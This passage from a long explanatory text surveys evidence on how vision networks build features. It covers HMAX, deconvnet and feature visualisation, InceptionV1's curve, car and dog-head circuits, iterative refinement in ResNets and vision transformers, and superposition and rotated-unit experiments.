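In the first formula, c₁, c₂ and so on are the unit's inputs, w₁, w₂ and so on are the values those inputs take when the unit's preferred pattern is present, and σ sets how closely the inputs must match those values. Suppose a unit prefers a horizontal and a vertical line together, so both w values are 1, and σ is 0.5. The unit outputs 1 when both lines are present, 0.14 when one is missing and 0.02 when both are missing. Fusion is this strong response to the two lines together, and a larger σ makes it less strict. With σ at 1, the value in the simplest version of HMAX, the unit still outputs 0.61 when one line is missing.

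The second formula pools units that have the same template at different positions or sizes, and outputs the strongest response. A sum would also tolerate shifts, but it can be as large for many poor matches as for one good one. Ten matches of 0.09 add up to 0.9, the same as a single match of 0.9, whereas the maximum is 0.09 for the ten poor matches and 0.9 for the single good one. A sum also grows as an object gets larger and covers more of the pooled units.

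In a test with pictures of bent paperclips, each of 21 model units was tuned to one view of one clip. On average, a unit responded more strongly to its own clip than to any of 60 others over a 31-degree range of rotation and a fourfold range of size. The rotation range for cells in trained monkeys was 42 degrees, but seeing the clips rock back and forth during training probably widened it. Rotation is harder to handle than a change of position or size because its effect on the picture depends on the object's three-dimensional shape. To recognise an object from all sides, the model has to learn several views separately and then pool them.

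The neocognitron and HMAX show that alternating the two operations can produce units that are both selective and tolerant, but their designers chose the alternation in advance. In an ordinary convolutional network, training sets the weights, so we have to examine trained networks to find out whether they learn the same scheme.

### What visualisation showed in trained networks

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, devised a way to show which pattern in a picture had activated a unit, using a reversed network they called a deconvnet. They ran the picture through the original network, kept the activation they wanted to study and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then worked back towards the pixels. At each pooling layer, they returned the value to the position that had held the maximum, which they had recorded as a "switch" during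 the forward pass. If a block had held 0, 3, 0 and 0, for example, the value went back to the second cell. They then applied the rectifier and a transposed version of the layer's filters, which spreads a value back over the patch it came from.

The resulting images showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours in the second layer. The third layer responded to textures, such as mesh, and to printed text. The fourth was more specific to particular classes, with units for dog faces and birds' legs. Zeiler and Fergus also reported that units in higher layers responded similarly to more varied versions of a pattern. The images therefore suggested that higher layers both combine more features and represent them more abstractly.

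A survey, *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), applied the method to CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and found the same order, with almost entire objects in the fourth and fifth layers. This is weak confirmation, because the two networks are so similar and the survey's description of the third layer nearly repeats Zeiler and Fergus's wording. Zeiler and Fergus also used their images to redesign AlexNet's first layer, where smaller filters moving in smaller steps preserved more features.

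The progression from simple to general features doesn't always start in the first layer. The first layer of a vision network usually contains Gabor filters, which respond to a few light and dark stripes at one orientation. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found them only in the third layer of a network made entirely of convolutional layers. The deconvnet also failed to produce sharp, recognisable images for this network's higher layers. Without max pooling, the network has no switches, which carry positions over from the original picture, so the clear images from other networks probably depended partly on those switches.

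Feature visualisation avoids this problem by creating an image from scratch. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to generate an image with a high score for a chosen class, and the same method works for any unit. A program starts with a blank or random image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels:

new pixel value = old value + step size × (change in activation ÷ change in pixel value)

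For the 3×3 edge filter, the quantity in brackets is the weight at that pixel as long as the filter's output is above zero. Each step therefore darkens the left column and brightens the right one, which produces an edge. In a later layer, the quantity depends on the whole image, so the program has to recalculate it after every step.

When a unit responds to a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the photograph alone can't show whether the dog or the lawn activates it. Olah and colleagues point out that everything in an image generated to activate the unit is there because it increased the activation. They treat this as causal evidence, although it doesn't establish how well such images help people predict a unit's behaviour. In 2017, Olah and two co-workers published generated images for many layers of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The images progress from edges through textures and patterns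 to parts and whole objects.

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that the interpretation of such images is subjective and usually comes from the people who invented the method. A sequence of images from edges to dogs is also compatible with assembly in stages, but doesn't show that the units in one layer are combined to form those in the next. A unit that responds to dogs might depend mostly on patches of fur, with no contribution from eyes or snouts. Examining the connections between units can help decide between these explanations.

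### Reading the weights of InceptionV1

In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compared a trained network to a computer program in which the contents of every variable are unknown. A weight of 0.8 between two units is hard to interpret until researchers know, for example, that one unit detects wheels and the other detects cars. Researchers therefore have to understand the units before the weights. If they mislabel an earlier unit, they will also misinterpret every unit it feeds.

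The weights also contain spatial information. A small grid of weights connects two units in neighbouring convolutional layers, with one weight for each relative position. When the earlier unit is active near the top of the patch, a positive weight in the top row increases the later unit's activation and a negative weight reduces it. Olah and colleagues call a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit.

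Their best-tested circuit detects curves. Units in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and much of their input comes from detectors of smaller curves in the fourth layer. The 5×5 grid of weights connecting a small-curve detector to a large-curve detector of the same orientation has strong positive weights along a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. A small piece of curve therefore helps activate the large-curve detector if it lies on the large curve and runs in the right direction. Small curves with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. The grids of the other large-curve detectors have the same pattern, rotated to match their orientation.

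To check this account, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and found that the units responded only near the expected orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a picture that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation, and it behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a full reimplementation. Rebuilding a unit is a much stricter test than explaining its weights plausibly, because an explanation that left out something important would produce a unit that behaves differently.

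### Fusion in the car circuit

The car detector is unit 447 in the eighth layer, if each of InceptionV1's blocks counts as one layer. The published diagram connects it to three units in the seventh layer. Since windows excite it near the top of its patch and wheels near the bottom, it depends on the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence. A simplified version with invented weights shows the effect:

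car = max(0, window at top + wheel at bottom − window at bottom − wheel at top − 1)

For an upright car with a window at 0.8 and a wheel at 0.9, the output is again 0.7. If the car is upside down, both parts inhibit the unit and the output is 0. A unit that only counted parts would respond equally to both pictures.

The weights support the claim that this unit draws on windows and wheels in a car-like arrangement. They don't establish how strictly it requires both, because that also depends on the threshold, and Olah and colleagues describe the positions of the weights rather than the threshold. The most natural reading is still that the unit combines the two features, because a car supplies both at once and so activates it more than either part alone. A direct test would compare the unit's response to whole cars with its response to pictures of only wheels or only windows.

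In the next layer, the network spreads the feature from the clean car detector over several units that mainly detect dogs, which is an example of superposition. Assembling features in stages can therefore produce an understandable unit in one layer that later layers don't preserve.

### Abstraction in the dog-head circuit

ImageNet, the image collection used to train InceptionV1, contains over a hundred dog breeds, and many of the network's units respond to dogs. Its circuit for dog heads spans four layers. Three properties of the weights support the view that this circuit has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which later units combine.

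First, the grids are lopsided in the right direction. Some units detect a head together with a neck, and a head detector excites them only on the side where the head belongs. The circuit combines the head and neck within each of the two pathways.

Second, the pathways have negative weights between them. If the evidence is 0.9 for a left-facing head and 0.3 for a right-facing head, subtracting each value from the other and applying the rectifier gives 0.6 for left and 0 for right, which removes the weaker interpretation. If both start at 0.9, both end at 0.

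Third, the final units have positive weights from both pathways, but at different positions. The region where a left-facing head excites the unit extends to one side of the centre, and the region for a right-facing head extends to the other, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. The unit therefore lines up the two versions before combining them, rather than just adding up dog heads in the neighbourhood.

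The network could have detected heads facing in either direction more simply, by responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. But such a unit would also respond to scrambled dog heads, much as a neocognitron would if it tolerated too much movement in one stage. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had found the more elaborate solution of learning separate views and pooling them. This resembles the way HMAX handles rotation, although nobody designed InceptionV1 to do it for dogs.

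The evidence is weaker than for curves. Olah and colleagues mention that eyes, snouts and other parts also influence the later head detectors without passing through the left and right pathways, but they don't report how much of the response comes by each route. They planned to test the explanation by editing the weights but had not done so when they published it. Removing the right-facing pathway, for instance, should reduce the final units' response to right-facing dogs much more than to left-facing ones.

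### Families of early units

The curve detectors form a family, a set of units in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. They differ in orientation and together cover the full 360 degrees. Researchers on the same project sorted all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. The table lists some of the main families, with the operation that best describes how each arises.

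| Layer | Families that appear | Main operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters, colour contrasts | Direct filtering of pixels |
| 2 | Gabor-like units that respond whichever side of an edge is dark | Abstraction |
| 3 | Lines, tiny curves, corners | Fusion |
| 4 | Larger curves, small circles, triangles | Fusion |
| 4 | Black-and-white detectors | Abstraction over colours, then inversion |
| 5 | Object boundaries, parted fur, eyes, crude small heads | Both |

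The second layer has units that closely resemble complex cells. Gabor filters in the first layer often come in pairs with opposite weights, so one responds where the other doesn't. A second-layer unit with positive weights from both members of a pair, and from other filters with similar orientations, responds to an edge whichever side is dark and almost regardless of its exact position. Each second-layer filter covers only one position, so it has a single weight for each first-layer unit, which makes the combination easy to read.

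Black-and-white detectors respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from units that detect colours, so any colour switches them off. They compute roughly "not (red or blue or green …)". A researcher who looked only for positive weights would miss what these units do.

Boundary detectors in the fifth layer combine several kinds of evidence for a boundary. Some of their input comes from high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as happens when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Boundary detectors add this clue to others, such as a change of colour, and respond in much the same way when the two sides are swapped.

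The catalogue supports gradual assembly, but not the neocognitron's strict alternation between layers that combine features and layers that generalise over them. Units that combine features and units that generalise over them occur in the same layer, and sometimes one unit does both.

### How far the examples extend

The car and dog-head circuits involve at most a few dozen of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units. The same researchers chose the examples, named the units and interpreted the weights. They may have picked the circuits that made sense, from a network that happened to be easier to interpret than others. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether such features are typical. Sceptics argue that networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns, or that people have misread units that seemed meaningful. Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated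 features, also don't fit an account that gives each unit one role.

The catalogue of early units partly addresses the criticism that examples were selectively chosen, because it includes every unit in five layers and lets readers inspect each unit's strongest connections. But it covers only about a tenth of the network, and the researchers spent just a few minutes on some units. They regard many of the families of units as categories of convenience. In the fifth layer, they also found many units that were too complicated to describe as simple patterns but not yet specific to any object. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of other networks, perhaps because little of the training signal reached them, so the network isn't unusually tidy in every respect.

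The main reply is that similar families appear in other networks. According to *Curve Detectors*, every vision model the researchers had explored in detail contained curve-detecting units. Olah and colleagues show both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They also found a couple of low-level families in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. These networks differ in design and some differ in training images, so the families can't be peculiar to InceptionV1.

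This reply works much better for early features than for the view as a whole. Olah and colleagues call their own comparison anecdotal and leave open whether the recurring families are typical. Correlated activity between units in two networks would not show that they detect the same feature, because a unit for fur texture and a unit for dogs' bodies would often be active in the same pictures. A convincing comparison would have to find the same features across several layers of different networks, connected by the same pattern of weights. Olah and colleagues had not done this for the car or dog-head circuits. Finding curve detectors in a 50-layer ResNet is also weak evidence about what most of its layers do, since it has many more layers than seem necessary to get from edges to objects.

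## The view that many layers refine features without making them more abstract

Many of the layers in a very deep network, such as a 50-layer ResNet, may mostly improve features that earlier layers have already computed. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argue that such a network has only a few levels of abstraction, with many layers working at each level. They add that the visualisations which seemed to show a new level in every layer came from older designs, which may work differently.

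### Correcting a feature instead of replacing it

A residual block, the group of layers that one skip connection in a ResNet bypasses, computes

output = input + change

and its layers supply only the change. Suppose a channel holds 0.7 as a rough estimate of how much a patch looks like fur. If the right value is 0.9, the block only has to add 0.2, and if the estimate is already right, it adds 0. To replace fur with an unrelated feature whose value is 0.1, the block has to add 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6, so it has to work out the old value in order to cancel it. Greff and colleagues argue that learning to cancel the input should be at least as hard as learning to copy it, which is the task that skip connections make unnecessary. The equation therefore favours corrections, but it doesn't rule out new features. A block can still build one in a channel that was close to zero.

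ResNets arrange their blocks in stages. The size of the maps and the number of channels stay the same within a stage and change between stages. Greff and colleagues propose that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the later ones reduce its error, a process they call iterative estimation. For each unit, they require that

average over all pictures of (estimate after a block − final value) = 0

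An estimate can be too high for one picture and too low for another, as long as the errors cancel out. Take a unit whose final values for two pictures are 1.0 and 0.4:

| | Picture A | Picture B | Average error | Size of each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| After block 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| After block 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The changes must then also average zero. Block 2, for example, adds 0.2 for picture A and −0.2 for picture B.

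Greff and colleagues tested this on a trained 50-layer ResNet, using 5,000 pictures. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low on average.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a unit could switch from fur to wheels and still have an average error of zero if its average activation stayed the same. The spread would also shrink if every block made a random change, because fewer changes remain near the end of the stage. What activates a unit after each block is better evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce the image patches that most strongly activate one unit in the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet. After the first block, six of the top nine patches showed shiny highlights and three showed light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed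 highlights. The unit kept roughly the same feature and became more selective by using more of the surroundings, which is a mild form of fusion.

Highway networks, a slightly older design, make the choice between keeping and replacing a value explicit. A learned gate T, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture:

output = T × new value + (1 − T) × old value

Each layer of a highway network sets a unit's value to a weighted average of its old value and a new estimate, with weight T on the new estimate. Greff and colleagues show that this is the best way to combine two noisy estimates of the same quantity. If the errors are independent and the new estimate has three times the variance of the old one, the best T is 0.25. In trained highway networks, most units copy their old value for any given picture, and the units that change differ from picture to picture.

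### Removing and reordering layers

If every layer built a new level of features out of the previous one, removing a layer would leave the next one with input it couldn't use. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this by removing parts of a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. To delete one of the network's 54 residual blocks, they set what the block adds to its input to zero and left the skip connection in place. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, and gave every layer 128 channels so that they could remove any layer.

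Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced it to guessing, an error of about 90% with ten classes. In the ResNet, deleting a single block made a noticeable difference only where the feature maps shrink, and even there the effect was modest. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten random blocks from the 110-layer network, the error rose to around 20%, compared with about 6% for the full network. Deleting 20 did severe damage. When they swapped pairs of blocks, putting some late blocks before early ones, the error rose gradually with the amount of disorder.

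Deleting a VGG layer would badly hurt accuracy even if the layer only reordered the channels, because the next layer's weights are fitted to the new order. The VGG result therefore doesn't show that each layer adds a level of abstraction. The ResNet result doesn't show that a deleted block only refined features, because losing a block that built an abstract feature would hardly change overall accuracy if that feature mattered for only a few pictures.

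Veit and colleagues prefer another explanation. With two blocks, F₁ and F₂, the output is

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

so information can pass through both blocks, either one or neither, which makes four paths. With 54 blocks there are 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, a group of separate networks that vote, although the paths share blocks and so aren't really separate. Nearly all the training signal came through paths only 5 to 17 blocks long. When they trained the network with just 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% with ordinary training.

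*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) takes this idea further by placing several residual functions side by side in each block. With ten per block, a 14-layer network reached an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. Two versions of the 110-layer ResNet, with about the same number of weights, had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. An 8-layer network did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was useful. These results fit the claim that a network needs fewer levels than a very deep ResNet has layers. They give less support to iterative estimation, because parallel functions can't correct one another.

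### Long runs of similar layers

Researchers can also compare what layers compute without removing any of them. One method is centred kernel alignment (CKA). They feed the same pictures through the network and, for each layer, make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of pictures. They then subtract the row and column averages from each table and measure how well two layers' tables match, on a scale from 0 to 1.

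Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared every pair of layers in ResNets of different sizes. The larger networks contained a long run of layers with almost the same activations, mostly in the last two of their three stages. Nguyen and colleagues call this block structure. It appeared when they made a network deeper or wider, and also when they trained the same network on less data. Networks without skip connections had it too, so those connections can't be the only cause.

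They then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer. In smaller networks, its accuracy rose all the way through, but in networks with block structure it hardly improved within that structure. Deleting blocks from the middle stage of these networks also did little harm. The extra layers seem redundant, which is a stronger claim than that they refine features. Going from 110 to 164 layers changed accuracy only from 94.3% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 73.9% on CIFAR-100.

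However, CKA exaggerates how similar the layers are. One pattern of activity accounts for most of the variation between pictures in each layer, and the run of similar layers almost disappears when Nguyen and colleagues remove that pattern. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the pattern to a small group of pictures with similar image statistics, so the layers could be changing other features while CKA mostly reflects these few pictures. The flat classifier accuracy and the harmless deletions are better evidence of redundancy.

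An earlier case study found something similar in a network without skip connections. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) introduced CNNVis, a tool that groups similar units and displays their features, activations and connections. One expert used it to compare networks with 7, 10 and 20 convolutional layers, which had error rates of 11.94%, 11.33% and 14.77% on CIFAR-10. In the 20-layer network, the expert found several consecutive layers whose weights were almost all positive.

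The inputs to these layers are never negative, since they come from rectifiers. With positive weights, the sums are mostly positive too, and the next rectifier leaves them unchanged. For example, if a and b are at least zero, max(0, 0.5a + 0.3b) is 0.5a + 0.3b. Several such layers stacked together still compute little more than one weighted sum. Without an effective threshold, they can't respond only when two features occur together, as the car unit does. The expert concluded that the layers were redundant and might be harming the network. This is one person's interpretation of one network, and the higher error may just reflect how hard it is to train very deep networks without skip connections.

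### How much transformers carry forward

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to compare layers in ResNets and vision transformers. ResNets showed clear stages, with little similarity between early and late layers, while the layers of vision transformers were much more alike from beginning to end. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of a transformer's, so the transformer reached comparable activations in fewer layers.

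Skip connections explain much of this uniformity. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the signal a skip connection carries with that of the change its layer adds, and found that the skip signal was relatively much larger in transformers than in ResNets. They also trained transformers with the skip connections removed from one block. The features in the layers before that block were then very different from those after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by 4%.

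A layer's changes can be important even when similarity is high. If a patch's vector has length 10 and a layer adds a change of length 1, the vector's direction turns by less than six degrees, even if that change decides the label.

The changes are also uneven across layers. Along with the image patches, a vision transformer usually processes a class token, an extra list of numbers that the network uses at the end to predict the label. In the first half of the network, the skip connections carry the class token forward largely unchanged, while the layers contribute more to the patches. In the second half, the patches are carried forward largely unchanged, while the layers contribute more to the class token. This looks more like two phases than one long refinement.

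### Features that are ready before the last layer

Refinement would also explain why the last layer isn't always the most specific to a class. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, searched for a small set of filters in each layer that still let the network recognise a given class. They then joined pictures of four classes into one image and measured the share of the filters' active pixels that fell on the picture of that class (the hit rate).

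In the VGG network, the hit rate began to rise in the eighth layer and peaked in the last two. In a 50-layer ResNet, it peaked in the 16th of the layers Hu and colleagues examined, before the last one, and was also high in the 12th to 14th. It also peaked early in a network trained on ImageNet whose skip connections came from an automatic search. Hu and colleagues conclude that deeper layers don't always carry higher-level meaning. But the hit rate measures whether activity lands on the right picture, which isn't quite the same as measuring the level of meaning. Units with wide receptive fields can mix the four pictures, however abstract the features they detect.

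A single block can also treat different features differently. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the next-to-last layer of a 50-layer ResNet, each a weighted combination of units. For every layer, they measured how well a linear formula could predict the final feature from that layer's activations, and defined

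complexity = 1 − average predictability over the layers

If a feature's predictability is 0.9 in each of four layers, its complexity is 0.1. If the values are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9, its complexity is 0.75. The simplest features included sky, grass, lines and watermarks, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

Fel and colleagues followed the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features through the network. After the third block, the skip connection carried nearly all the information for the simple features, and later blocks altered it little. The complex features formed gradually, through both the skip connections and the blocks' computations. The same block can therefore pass on a simple feature, such as a colour, almost unchanged while helping to build a complex one, such as an ear.

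But both views are consistent with features forming gradually. Predictability would rise slowly whether a network sharpened a rough ear detector block by block or combined detectors for parts of an ear. Complexity in this sense also differs from abstraction, since curves count as complex even though InceptionV1 detects them as early as its fifth layer.

### Refinement within stages, abstraction between them

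Defenders of the hierarchy can accept most of these findings if abstraction increases from one stage to the next and the blocks within a stage refine features. Greff and colleagues propose this compromise themselves. The ResNet experiments fit it. Veit and colleagues found that the blocks where the feature maps shrink matter most, and Raghu and colleagues found clear stages.

But engineers chose where those stages begin. At each boundary the maps shrink, the number of channels grows and the skip connection has to convert its input to match. These changes could make the layers on either side less similar, and the boundary blocks harder to remove, even if the features became no more abstract. Vision transformers offer a fairer test because their standard design has no built-in stages.

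Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, divided a transformer's layers into consecutive phases so that layers were similar within a phase and different between phases. They then replaced the layers in each phase with a single trained block that runs repeatedly. The new network had to reproduce the activations of every original layer, as well as the final output. The original network, DINOv2, is an image model whose activations are useful for many tasks, and it reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier on top. With the same kind of classifier, two reused blocks reached 81.2%, three reached 83.0% and four reached 83.2%.

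Jacobs and colleagues also swapped layers of DINOv2. Swaps within a phase preserved its accuracy, but swaps between phases made its accuracy collapse. When they slightly disturbed the activations in another experiment, later layers moved them back towards their original path, as expected if layers make iterative corrections. These results are the best evidence for the compromise, because the model wasn't designed to have phases.

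Some of the regularity still comes from the design, since in smaller experiments reused blocks imitated untrained transformers even better than they imitated trained ones. The replacement blocks also didn't perform exactly the same operation each time, because they received a signal indicating which layer they were replacing, which improved their accuracy. Classification results understate how much performance is lost by reusing blocks. When the task was to label every pixel, two blocks scored 39.6 and three scored 43.0, compared with 47.5 for the original model.

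In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026), Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues went further and trained transformers with only one block, which they ran 12 or 24 times. The table gives these models' accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | Numbers per patch | Steps | Different weights at each step | One block reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% |
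| Base | 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Large | 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% |

Separate weights for each layer hardly matter in the larger models, but the small one loses ten points without them. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026) recovered most of a similar loss in *One Block, Multiple Depths* by letting part of the block vary. They stored four versions of its fully connected network and blended them in proportions that depended only on the step. This raised a small model from 70.6% to 78.2%, close to the 79.9% of a standard transformer. In a base-sized model, the same method reached 83.0%, against 82.8% with separate layers. So different depths need somewhat different operations, at least in small models.

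A wide block may contain several operations and apply different ones depending on its input. Byra and colleagues found signs of this in the class token, for which the parts of the weights that mattered most changed from step to step, with a marked shift around steps 8 and 9 in the fully connected network. When the model had to answer early, its accuracy stayed low for about the first six steps and then rose sharply.

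Reusing a block doesn't keep features at one level of abstraction. Byra and colleagues generated images that strongly activated three neurons at each of the 12 steps. The weights were the same at every step, yet the images went from simple repeating textures at early steps to more structured patterns at later ones. Under iterative estimation, a unit should keep its feature and improve the estimate, but these neurons came to prefer different patterns. Three examples can't show how common this is, but because it can happen, success with reused blocks, including the phases in DINOv2, doesn't establish that the layers within a phase only refine features.

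## The view that features are directions across units

A third view is that a network stores a feature as a pattern of activity across many units, so it is a mistake to explain the network by following single units through it, as the assembly and refinement views do. If this is right, the number of interpretable units in a layer doesn't reliably indicate how many features the layer has learned.

A layer with two units turns each picture into two numbers, which give a point on a graph. With 256 units, the point lies in a space of 256 dimensions. A unit's activation is the point's position along one axis. A direction is any line through this space, and the point's position along it is a weighted sum of the activations. For example, if the activations are 3 and 4, the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Units in the next layer compute weighted sums, so they can use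 a feature that lies along a direction as easily as one that has its own unit.

### Three features in two units

The main reason to look beyond single units is that many are polysemantic. One InceptionV1 unit, for example, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, so its activation alone doesn't show which of the three is in the picture. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores features as overlapping directions because natural images contain more useful features than a layer has units. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) cite recent evidence that networks do this even though their layers are non-linear.

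Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs features for cats, cars and boats. It can use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations for a picture are the sum of the directions for the features it shows. To read a feature back, a unit in the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a rectifier. For a picture of a car, the sum for "car" is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The sums for "cat" and "boat" are both −0.5, which the rectifier turns into 0.

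| Picture shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5, an effect called interference. When only one feature is present, the rectifier removes the interference by setting the negative readings to zero. When a cat and a car appear together, each of their readings falls to half its proper value. When all three features appear, their directions cancel out and the layer responds as it would to an empty picture.

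Superposition therefore works best for rare features. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of pictures, a picture with a cat has a 2% chance of also containing a car or a boat. If each appears in half of all pictures, the chance is 75%. Interference also shrinks as the number of units grows. Two random directions across 256 units typically overlap by about 0.06, where 1 means identical, so the layer has room for far more than 256 directions that barely interfere with one another. Features should also need to overlap less in a wider layer.

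Both units in the example are polysemantic. The first rises for cats and falls for cars and boats, and the second rises for cars and falls for boats. (Activations can be negative before a rectifier, or in the sums that a transformer's skip connections carry forward.) Neither unit is much use alone, but together they identify any single object. In feature abstraction, a unit also responds to several things, but abstraction drops the difference between them, whereas superposition relies on other units to preserve it.

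A layer can have polysemantic units without using superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles but don't line up with the units. If "cat" is (0.71, 0.71) and "car" is (0.71, −0.71), both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, and there are no more of them than units. The other two possibilities are that the network stores features non-linearly, or that it has compositional representations with no separate features to find.

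### Rotating AlexNet's units

If features can lie along any direction, there is no obvious reason for single units to match human concepts. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues claimed that units in the higher layers match human concepts no better than random combinations of units do. If that were true, a unit's match with its label would be somewhat accidental, since a random combination of units could be labeled equally well.

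*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports a direct test of this claim. The researchers randomly rotated the activations of the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. This produced 256 new values, each a weighted mixture of all the original units. A rotation keeps every distance and angle between activation vectors, so a later layer could undo it exactly. They then matched the new values to concepts in the same way as ordinary units.

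The rotated values had 80% fewer unique detectors, and larger rotations left fewer detectors than smaller ones. The researchers also applied ten complete rotations to each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which had started with more.

They also checked whether a network could learn from rotated features. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers and retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore classify scenes almost as well with far fewer interpretable units, so high accuracy doesn't explain why units match concepts.

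The earlier claim may have come from judging directions only by the images that activated them most. For some concepts, such as heads, these images looked highly consistent for a random combination of units, so the combination could easily seem as good a detector as the best single unit. Only measuring the overlap with outlines across the whole image collection showed that it was worse.

Units probably differ from random directions partly because the rectifier acts on each unit separately. If two units have the values 2 and −1 before the rectifier, they have 2 and 0 after it. Every picture that makes the first positive and the second negative ends up on the first unit's axis, so that unit alone represents them. The rectifier doesn't move pictures onto any direction between the axes in this way. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial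 and Biological Neural Systems*, reasoned that units that are often active alone should be easier to interpret. As they expected, units whose activity closely followed the layer's average were less interpretable.

Training choices can weaken the alignment. When the Network Dissection researchers added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of interpretable units dropped markedly. They suspect, but didn't separately test, that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its features as it learns.

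The rotation experiment refutes the claim that any direction is as good as a unit, but it doesn't show that units are the best directions, because random directions are a weak comparison. Suppose the best direction for "cat" combines 0.8 of one unit with 0.6 of another. The first unit overlaps with that direction by 0.8, while a random direction across 256 units typically overlaps with it by about 0.06. The unit would then represent "cat" much better than the random direction, but not as well as the mixture. To find out whether such mixtures exist, researchers have to search for good directions instead of drawing them at random.

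### Searching for better directions

Klindt and colleagues searched for directions in an early layer of a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used K-means, which sorts images into groups with similar patterns of activity across the layer's 256 units, and took the centre of each group as a direction. To score a direction, they took the five images that activated it most and averaged the similarity of every pair, measured with another network trained to recognise images. The idea is that a direction with a single clear meaning should have top images that look alike.

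K-means directions scored highest, followed by directions from a sparse autoencoder and then single units. The directions were also more predictable when a program had to work out which of two new images would activate them more. This held whether the program compared colours, visual structure or class labels, though the advantage was largest for colour and smallest for class labels. When Klindt and colleagues moved gradually from one group's centre to another's, the score dropped sharply for the directions in between.

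Klindt and colleagues also scored how interpretable the sum of every pair of units in the layer was and compared it with the better unit of the pair. Most sums scored worse, but a sizeable share scored better, including some from pairs whose activities were uncorrelated. Units that were already easy to interpret had the least to gain. This pattern fits the idea that some features have their own unit and others are spread over several.

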